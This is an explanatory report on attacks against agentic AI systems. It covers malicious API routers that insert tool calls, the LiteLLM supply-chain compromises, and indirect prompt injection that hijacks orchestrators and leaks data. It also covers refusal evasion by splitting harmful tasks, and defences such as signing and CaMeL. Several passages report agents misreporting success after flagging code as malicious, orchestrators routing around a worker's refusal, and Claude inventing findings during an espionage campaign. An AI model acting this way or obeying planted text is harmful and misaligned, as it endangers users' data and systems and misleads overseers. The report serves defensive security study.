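Coding agents have their own protections, such as approval settings and automatic review. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether these protections would stop a malicious tool call that a router had inserted (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*).

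The researchers used four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, divided equally among running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. Each agent worked on three real programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each combination of settings. To keep the runs comparable, the researchers had the router replay recorded model answers and insert one malicious call at a random point.

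The agents blocked none of the malicious calls. The researchers varied how well the router disguised its change, from replacing the whole response to regenerating it so that the explanation matched the malicious call. Even the crudest version always worked, so better disguises made no difference.

Stricter settings didn't help either. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to let the agent read files but not change anything. In the tested version, this restriction was only an instruction to the model, so the harness still ran a call that the router had added later. Under some other settings, a model reviews risky actions, but the review requests went through the same router.

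These results apply to agents working without a person's approval. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which the user confirms actions, to avoid depending on human decisions. A careful user might well notice a strange command, but users who judged the agent by its results would have had little reason to look. The malicious calls lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

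The researchers then added two alternative kinds of check to Claude Code. An allow-list let commands contact only approved websites and install only approved packages. A separate model reviewed each pending call through a direct connection that bypassed the router. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each check blocked, for the crudest and the best-disguised changes. The last column shows how many of the blocked calls were harmless, as a range over four levels of disguise.

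| Check | Crudest change | Best-disguised change | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 34.9% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

Qwen3.6-Plus was the best reviewer overall, but it let through about half of the disguised calls. In the runs that the researchers broke down by tool type, edits to existing files never went to a reviewer, and these made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls. A stronger reviewer that checked every call would probably do better. The experiment didn't include any reviewer from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

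Liu and colleagues got a very different result for allow-lists. In a synthetic test, their allow-list blocked every malicious command and wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless ones. This is probably because all of their malicious commands downloaded something from an unapproved site or installed an unapproved package, which is what an allow-list checks for. Many of Fu and colleagues' calls did neither. For example, a call can put a bug in a new file without involving a website or package. Liu and colleagues' allow-list blocked nothing when the attacker knew about it and planned accordingly.

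A second check scores each tool call for suspicious features. In tests, it flagged 89% of plain malicious calls but only about half of the disguised ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, so an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would trigger about 13 false alarms, which is a lot for a developer to review.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An organisation can avoid outside API routers by running its own gateway, but it must then protect that gateway. LiteLLM is the best-known open-source gateway. Fu and colleagues count more than 240 million downloads of its container image, a ready-to-run package of the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two compromised versions of LiteLLM.

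The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, which LiteLLM's developers used in their release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, which probably let them steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. *Security Update* (LiteLLM, 2026) and *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) both give this explanation, though neither treats it as certain. The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and did not change the public source code, so inspecting that code would not have revealed the attack.

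The first version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC and ran its malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. According to the security company Integrity360, the second version, 1.82.8, followed 13 minutes later. Its malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

The code searched for passwords and keys, including cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A gateway is a particularly good target for theft because it holds provider keys. None of these accounts describes the code altering tool calls, although attackers who control a gateway could also do that.

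A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. Version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led researchers at the company FutureSearch to investigate. The security company Trend Micro thinks the theft would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, while Willison says they were available for "just a few hours". The shorter figure is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, repeat the 40-minute figure but add that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. The sensible window to use is 10:39 to 16:00, since LiteLLM tells anyone who installed it between those times to check for the compromised versions.

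Users of LiteLLM's hosted service or official container image were safe because neither used the new versions from PyPI. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, since other software, such as agent frameworks, can install it automatically.

The number of victims is uncertain. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, puts the impact at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view. The summary also doesn't separate organisations that installed the packages from those whose secrets the attackers stole, so 2,500 is best read as a rough estimate of exposure.

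### Later attacks on LiteLLM gateways

Attackers have since exploited at least two flaws in LiteLLM itself. The first was in the code that checks a user's access key. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, someone with no login could read the gateway's database, and perhaps change it, and so reach the credentials the gateway manages. The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). On 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit and set a three-day deadline for fixing it.

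The second flaw let any user with a valid login run commands on the gateway's server (The Hacker News, 2026). CISA added it to the same catalogue on 8 June (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, 2026). LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.7.

The security company Wiz set up decoy servers, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tried to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency on them. The decoys show that attackers are looking for such servers, but not how often they break into real ones.

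*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of about 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no login, which would have made them easy targets. Wiz also found that an attacker who had logged in could take full control of the server through the feature that lets operators write their own guardrails.

A warning may concern a flaw that already has a fix. In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more flaws. Crosley traced one of them to its advisory and found that LiteLLM had released a fix in April, six months earlier. Only operators who had not updated since then were still at risk from it.

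On 21 October, attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases a second time. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The key led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then to a compromised version, 1.107.0. This time, LiteLLM's own release process published the bad version on PyPI and as a container image, so the container image was no longer a safe alternative.

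### Which defences exist today?

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the model provider, which removes the intermediary. Any developer with an account can do this, but they lose the single key for many models and have to handle fallbacks in the application. People in countries where the provider doesn't sell, who are among the main customers of resellers, can't use this defence.

Developers who need an intermediary can at least choose one with a known owner and a contract. They can also require a person's approval for risky commands, run the agent in an isolated environment, and keep a record of every response. The record won't stop an attack, but it will help establish what happened. Crosley advises against ever letting an agent run without approvals when it uses a router that someone else controls.

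Organisations that run their own gateway can pin its version by installing one exact release instead of the newest. Pinning protected people from the compromised releases in March and would have done so in October. But a pinned version keeps its flaws until it is updated. After the March attack, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 as safe. That version contained both flaws that CISA later listed, so an organisation that followed the advice and didn't update again was open to attack within weeks. Pinning works only if someone also watches for security fixes and installs them promptly.

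LiteLLM has signed its container images since March, so users can check whether an image came from the company or is someone else's fake. Signing protects users much less when attackers control the release process, as they did in October, because that process may sign the attackers' version too.

Limited keys reduce the damage if a key is stolen. An organisation can give each application its own gateway key, with access to only a few models and a low spending limit, and keep the providers' keys inside the gateway. This protection fails if the gateway leaks the providers' keys. Crosley describes a flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in August, that let anyone with a valid gateway key make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of their choice. Until the operator installed the fix, someone who stole a limited key could use it to get provider keys that didn't have those limits.

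These measures are all available now, but none of them proves that a tool call came from the model. The provider would have to sign its responses to make that possible. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs parts of a message so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

Luo and colleagues built a version for tool calls, called sign-c. The provider's side computes and signs the following record:

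*b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))*

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the agent's request and *c* is the part of the response that the harness acts on. κ keeps only the parts of the request and response that affect what the harness will do, and puts them in a standard form. H turns each result into a short fingerprint that changes if any of those parts changes. A small program next to the agent computes the same record from what it received. If the record doesn't match the signature, the program discards the response before the harness can run anything.

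In the shop example, changing $40 to $400 would change the fingerprint of the tool call, so the check would fail. Including the session and turn stops a router from reusing a genuine refund request from an earlier conversation. The standard form matters because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the exact text and cause their traffic to be rejected too.

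A dishonest router could remove the signature, so the program has to know in advance that the provider signs its responses and reject any unsigned one. It must get this information, and the key for checking signatures, through a channel that the router doesn't control. The router could still block the response, but the user would notice.

In the researchers' tests, sign-c caught all 411 altered coding responses and accepted all 694 genuine responses in a separate set. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 18 seconds. The test for false alarms covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. The researchers did not test responses that arrive in pieces or that a router translates between providers' formats, both of which are common.

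Signatures would also leave several problems unsolved. Sign-c doesn't cover ordinary text, so a router could still change what the shop's agent tells the customer. Signing doesn't stop a router from copying secrets, although sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides the content from the router. And a valid signature shows only that the model wrote the tool call. If the model was following instructions planted in the customer's attachment, the provider would still sign the malicious call.

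Liu and colleagues propose a similar signature that also covers the model's name, which would help resellers' customers check that they are getting the model they paid for. In April, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and in October Crosley still described signing as something for providers to add. Signing seems to add so little overhead that providers have few technical reasons to wait, though they may not want to help resellers who break the providers' terms.

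Another option is to restrict what the router's operator can see. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) presents AEGIS, a router that decrypts traffic only inside a protected area of the processor, where even the operator can't read or change it. The user's software can check which program is running there before it sends anything. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack in the researchers' tests. Unlike signing, it also protects secrets from the operator, but it is a research system, and operators who want to steal secrets have little reason to install it.

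## Can text that one agent reads take over the orchestrator?

An attacker can change what a system of agents does through text that one agent reads, without accessing a gateway or altering a tool call in transit. An orchestrator chooses its next step partly from its workers' reports, which may include text from a hostile web page, email or file. If the orchestrator acts on that text, the attacker gains influence over the other agents, including those that never read the original.

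Suppose an employee of the shop asks the triage agent to summarise the day's refund claims, and a fraudster has attached a document to one of them falsely stating that the claim needs a further step. The agent that reads attachments repeats this in its report. The triage agent then assigns the step to the refund agent, which receives an ordinary instruction from its usual source. The employee asked for nothing harmful, and each agent carried out a request that looked legitimate. Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

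### Tests on three open-source frameworks

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents exchange, such as file contents, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators use metadata to decide which agent to call next, and much of their value comes from responding sensibly to errors. The researchers wrote hostile content that imitated routine metadata.

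They tested it on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks whose agents can browse the web, read files and run code. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, and the attacker tried to make the system run a program that would hand over control of the user's computer. The researchers changed the agent that runs code so that it wrote a unique marker to a file instead of running the program, and counted an attack as successful if the marker appeared. The table shows the attack success rates, most of them based on about 60 runs.

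| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

The last column averages the figures for each model. The paper's headline range is lower, 45% to 64%, apparently because its AutoGen averages come from a different test, in which the hostile file was already on the user's computer.

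Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that they have found a different kind of attack, but it still fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, because their hostile page is planted text that an agent reads and acts on. The comparison shows that a system can resist the familiar templates and still be highly vulnerable to text that resembles its own internal messages.

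It also shows that a model's refusals may do little to protect the system around it. When users asked directly for the same kind of malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of cases when the request came through a web page.

The logs contain a possible explanation. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent labelled the code as malicious but still reported success, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, so the file-reading agent wrote a harmful program of its own and a third agent ran it. Pluto Security describes a related weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, where the orchestrator did not treat a sub-model's refusal as a warning and went on planning with other tools.

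All four models date from 2024, and every system in the test could run code without a person's approval, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Leaking data that the attacker cannot query

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied data theft in a system with a basic safeguard that much earlier research left out. Its database agent has only the access rights of the person using it. An employee without the right privileges can't get colleagues' social security numbers by asking the agent for them or by jailbreaking it, because the agent can't reach the private table.

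The attacker instead plants text in the public table and relies on a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. If the attack works, it goes as follows:

1. The database agent reads the planted text along with the answer, and uses the privileged user's rights to fetch the private numbers.
2. Its report gives the orchestrator the numbers and asks it to send them to an outside address.
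3. The orchestrator assigns this to a notification agent, which sends the email.

The access controls work correctly throughout, since this user may read the private table and may send email.

The researchers tried ten planted texts with five user questions in systems with different numbers of agents. They counted an attack as a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The two smaller systems had no agent that could send email, so the attacker's goal there was to copy the private data into the public table. The table shows the average number of user questions per leak for a medium-sized database whose layout the attacker did not know.

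| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator | With a notification agent too | With two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | 450 | no leaks | no leaks |

If a leak takes *n* questions on average, the chance of at least one leak after *k* questions is:

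*1 − (1 − 1/n)^k*

In the main system, which had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, GPT-4.1 leaked about once in 34 questions. At that rate, the chance of a leak after 100 questions that bring up the planted text would be about 95%. A skilled attacker could do better, because the average includes planted texts that rarely worked. The most effective kind needed only 10 to 17 questions against GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database. However, the attacks also cut the share of ordinary questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly from 98% to 65%, so users might notice that something was wrong.

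Adding agents had no consistent effect. An orchestrator made the database agent easier to attack with three of the models and harder with the other two, although the results for o4-mini and Sonnet 4 are based on only one or two leaks each. Adding a report agent and a scheduling agent to the main system barely changed the attack success rate against the GPT-4.1 models but halved it against Gemini. An operator therefore can't predict how safe a group of agents will be by testing one agent alone.

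Which model reads the text seems to matter more. Naik and colleagues paired Sonnet 4, the most resistant model, with GPT-4.1-mini, the least resistant. When Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the workers, the attacker needed between 6 and 16 questions per leak. With the roles reversed, the attacker never succeeded in most versions of the test and needed at least 84 questions per leak in the rest. The researchers explain that GPT-4.1-mini rephrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so Sonnet 4 saw nothing suspicious. A cost router may well assign the weak model to read the record.

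### What agents know about each other

Agents from different companies need a shared protocol to find and instruct one another. The dominant one, according to Lotfi and colleagues, is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and more than 150 organisations have adopted. A2A leaves most questions of trust to the developers who use it.

Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do, but A2A provides no way to check whether the description is true. A hostile agent could claim to handle refunds, receive customers' details and return invented results.

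A2A also identifies only the immediate caller. If the shop's refund agent instructs a payment company's agent, which then instructs a bank's agent, the bank's agent can identify the payment company's agent but not the shop or the employee whose request started the task. It has to decide whether to move money without being able to identify who authorized the transfer. Conversations also have an identifier but no owner, so any authenticated agent that obtains a valid identifier can join the conversation, read its history and add text that affects later tasks.

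Current web standards can already address the identity problem with a signed record of each delegation and credentials that work only for a particular sender and recipient. Lotfi and colleagues object that A2A makes these protections optional, so an agent can't assume that its partners use them.

Better identity records would not have stopped OMNI-LEAK. A complete record would have correctly shown that a privileged user started the task, but not who wrote the text in the public table.

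### A case in a commercial product

The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that an attacker could use this kind of planted text against Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's widely used business software. The security company AppOmni had found the problem and published its own account.

AppOmni's tester used an account that could not read other people's tickets to create a support ticket containing planted instructions. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could not carry out the instructions alone, so it recruited a more powerful agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker's account administrator rights or emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on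 throughout.

By default, ServiceNow grouped agents that shared a chat channel into one team and let them discover each other. The agents also ran with the rights of the person who started the conversation, as in OMNI-LEAK.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. ServiceNow has a point, because the attack depends on settings that customers control and works only if the tools run without a person's approval. But unsafe defaults are a serious weakness, because AppOmni found that many administrators don't know these features exist. AppOmni gives no success rate, and sells a product that monitors for such attacks.

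Its advice also applies to other products. Operators can require a person's approval before an agent edits records or sends email, and can keep agents that read outsiders' text on a different team from agents with powerful tools. Approval takes staff time, and separating the agents loses some of the flexible cooperation the feature was meant to provide.

Other platforms have had related problems. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) reports that researchers abused a Copilot Studio feature that lets agents reuse each other's capabilities, triggering sensitive actions outside the usual audit controls. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Amazon Bedrock with its built-in guardrail off. An attacker using the chat persuaded a worker agent to file a fraudulent refund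 ticket. The guardrail stopped every attack once the team turned it on. That is encouraging, but text typed into a chat is easier to screen than text that reaches an agent later from a ticket or a database.

### Checking whether each step fits the task

One defence compares every action with the user's request. In OMNI-LEAK, the user asked for Mark's department, so sending an email full of social security numbers clearly doesn't match that request.

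Many legitimate tasks are harder to judge because they depend on outside data. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The account number has to come from the file, so the system can't ban outside data from payments. *Agent-Sentry* uses a language model to classify whether each value came from the kind of content the file normally holds or from a passage of instructions. Even if the model made no mistakes, this check would not show whether the bill was genuine.

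*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) starts from an expected plan, which lists the tools for the task and the permitted source of each important value. If the agent departs from the plan, a model judges whether the departure is a reasonable extra step or suspicious. This lets the agent adapt, but it makes security depend on the model's judgement. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls accurate judgement of this kind an open problem.

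Checking one agent at a time may miss an attack in which each step looks reasonable. *SafeFlow* (2026) therefore tracks untrusted content through messages, delegated tasks and tool calls, so the system can examine the whole chain.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured a combination of simpler checks. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 examples of each. Four defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

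- Each message between agents carries a signature and a record of its origin.
- A filter at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions hidden in data.
- Each agent can use only the tools for its role, and the infrastructure enforces this.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication.

Signatures alone can't explain much of this gain against planted text, because an honest worker that repeats the text would still sign its report. Limiting tools is the most dependable of the four defenses, since an agent without email access can't send an email, whatever it reads. But an agent can still do harm with the tools it legitimately has, and tool limits alone cut the success rate of attacks through tool results only from 43% to 34%.

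The checks added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds, which few users would notice. False alarms could be more of a nuisance, because the boundary filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content and a typical task involved 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, about 30% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how many tasks the system still completed. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their set of attacks was fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

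### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A stricter defence settles the plan before any agent reads untrusted text. Fixing only the order in which agents take turns isn't enough, because hostile text can still change what each agent does with its turn. One of the AutoGen systems in Triedman and colleagues' tests used a fixed order, and it had the highest average attack success rate.

CaMeL, a 2025 design for single agents, fixes which actions the agent can take before it reads untrusted data. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and when. A separate model, with no access to tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted data. Hostile text may corrupt a value in the program but can't add a step to it. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent can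 follow only the paths in a plan made from trusted information.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the property can disappear when several such agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. Every agent used CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator's plan put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it included an extra step in its plan that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

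The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They also prove that it is a general problem. Take any agent with a tool that returns untrusted data, in a system where a parent agent gives instructions to its child agents:

- If the agent has a child, some user request will make it call the tool and then write an instruction to the child that contains the result.
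- If the agent has a parent, some user request will make the parent ask for the tool's result and then put it into a second instruction to the same agent.

Either way, untrusted text reaches a planner as an instruction. The proof assumes, realistically, that users can ask for such sequences of steps. It shows that every system of this kind has at least one vulnerable request, though others may be safe.

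CaMeL still helps when an attack has to change the plan of the agent that first reads the hostile text. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each agent in an OMNI-LEAK system, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence because the attack often fails even without CaMeL. The stronger reason for confidence is that the database agent writes its plan before it sees the planted text, so the text can't make it query the private table.

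### Keeping instructions and data apart

Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL to stop boundary laundering. It splits every message between agents into an instruction that the receiving agent's planner can read and data that the planner can't see but its program can use. The software that runs these programs rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

In the shop, the triage agent might send the instruction "refund the order with the amount provided" and put the order number and the amount in the data part. If a fraudster has added text to the order record, that text also goes in the data part, so the refund agent's planner never reads it.

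The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of the AgentDojo benchmark to groups of agents. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents could still complete on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Each pair of figures in the table shows the completion rate without a defence and then with multi-CaMeL.

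| Model | Attack success rate with no defence | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed | AssetOpsBench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% → 66.0% | 87.5% → 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% → 52.6% | 88.4% → 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% → 24.7% | 81.2% → 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% → 26.8% | 75.9% → 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% → 7.2% | 64.3% → 26.8% |

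The models that most needed protection also had the largest drops in task completion. GPT-4.1 went from completing more than three quarters of the MultiAgentDojo tasks to about a quarter. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell far less, but its security did not measurably improve, because every attack on it had already failed. Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are harder to interpret because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

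Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan too early. If the shop's refund agent finds signs of fraud halfway through a task, an ordinary orchestrator can call in a fraud specialist, but a multi-CaMeL orchestrator can do so only if the original plan allowed for it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional performance loss from separating instructions from data as modest. That is fair for AssetOpsBench, where giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points and the separation lowered it by another 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, the separation lowered performance by about 9 more points on average, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.2% to zero. For an operator who expects only attacks like those in the benchmark, that security gain seems too small to justify the loss.

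The argument for spending more on a fixed plan is that attackers adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition succeed against some recent Gemini and Claude models, but that every model tested became much less resistant as the attacker grew more capable. A fixed plan doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. It is therefore most attractive for tasks such as refunds, where the planner can foresee most of the steps and a single successful attack could have serious consequences.

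Even then, the protection covers only the plan. If the plan is to pay a refund when the records show two charges, a forged record can still trigger the refund, because the plan already allows that step. CaMeL can enforce separate rules about such data, such as a ban on emailing private information to outsiders, but the researchers ran their tests without any. The software also misses some indirect ways untrusted data can affect a value, so the current version may not always enforce the separation.

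Multi-CaMeL is designed for systems in which a parent agent calls its workers and receives their results. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals. A chain of handoffs would also need a different design, because under OpenAI's default settings each new agent receives the whole conversation, including any hostile text an earlier agent has read.

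## Can a harmful task be split so that no model sees it whole?

In the attacks described so far, an outsider hijacks an innocent user's agents. But the person running the orchestrator may also misuse it, and the main obstacle then is that the worker agents may refuse.

A model can base a refusal only on what it reads. Suppose someone splits a harmful task into parts that achieve its aim only when combined, and sends each part to a model in a fresh conversation. The model can correctly judge every part to be ordinary work, and the person still achieves the aim without a jailbreak. Training the model to refuse more reliably wouldn't help unless it also began to refuse ordinary work.

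### Combining a capable model with a permissive one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extends earlier work on dividing tasks for a single model by adding a second model. Many harmful tasks have one part that is hard but harmless and another that is easy but harmful. A capable model will do the first, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the second.

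The test used 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. The table shows how often three weak models succeeded on their own, on their own with the task divided, and together with Claude 3 Opus.

| Weak model | Alone | Alone, task divided | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
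| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Dividing the task didn't help much without a second model. The increase from about 3% to 43% was the largest in the experiment. Mistral 7B and Mixtral could each do about a quarter of the tasks alone, but Mistral 7B gained about 25 points and Mixtral only six.

These results are dated, since today's open models could probably write such code without help. Combining models now matters mainly for harder tasks, and only to people who need the capable model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) explicitly assumes, in its version of the attack, that the attacker doesn't know the answer and wants the strong model to supply it.

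### Tests on newer models

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, as the orchestrator of stronger GPT-5.2 workers. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises. When it directed the workers, which saw only narrow engineering tasks, the system solved 37% to 40% of the exercises. This weakens the objection that only an expert could divide a task well. However, the exercises were practice puzzles, and real targets may be harder to attack this way.

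*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect of dividing a task without mixing model families. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were given two harmful goals, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, which an expert had divided into parts. The average success rate was 18.7% when the models received the parts in a single request, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate conversations. As the success rate rose, refusals made up a smaller share of the failures.

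Unlike Jones and colleagues, Isak and Dressman found that splitting a task helped even without a second model, probably because the 2024 tasks still contained one openly harmful part, which Claude refused, while the newer tasks had only harmless-looking parts.

Two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful rise. Neither of the experiment's goals requires a frontier model, so the experiment shows that splitting a task can get past refusals, but not that it gives people dangerous new abilities.

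The orchestrator can also refuse a harmful task if it is a well-behaved model in a product the attacker did not build. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested a computer-use system with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the worker, on 80 tasks that had previously led to unsafe outcomes. Once the orchestrator had divided a task, the worker no longer had the context that made the task unsafe. The orchestrator refused more often when it had to delegate in large pieces than in small ones. Companies can use this finding in designing products, but it does not protect against people who write their own orchestrator.

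### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

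The group built orchestration software around Claude that split each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing login details and extracting data, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and only the software kept track of the whole attack. The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so the case doesn't show how far they would have got just by splitting up the attacks.

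Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

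The deception worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of the activity, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their records. It says that the pace and pattern of requests support the 80% to 90% figure, but doesn't show the calculation. Anthropic also saw only what the group did through Claude. If people also worked with other tools, their share was larger than the estimate suggests. The claim that the group divided its attacks is easier to accept, because Brown and colleagues later got a similar method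 to work in tests.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

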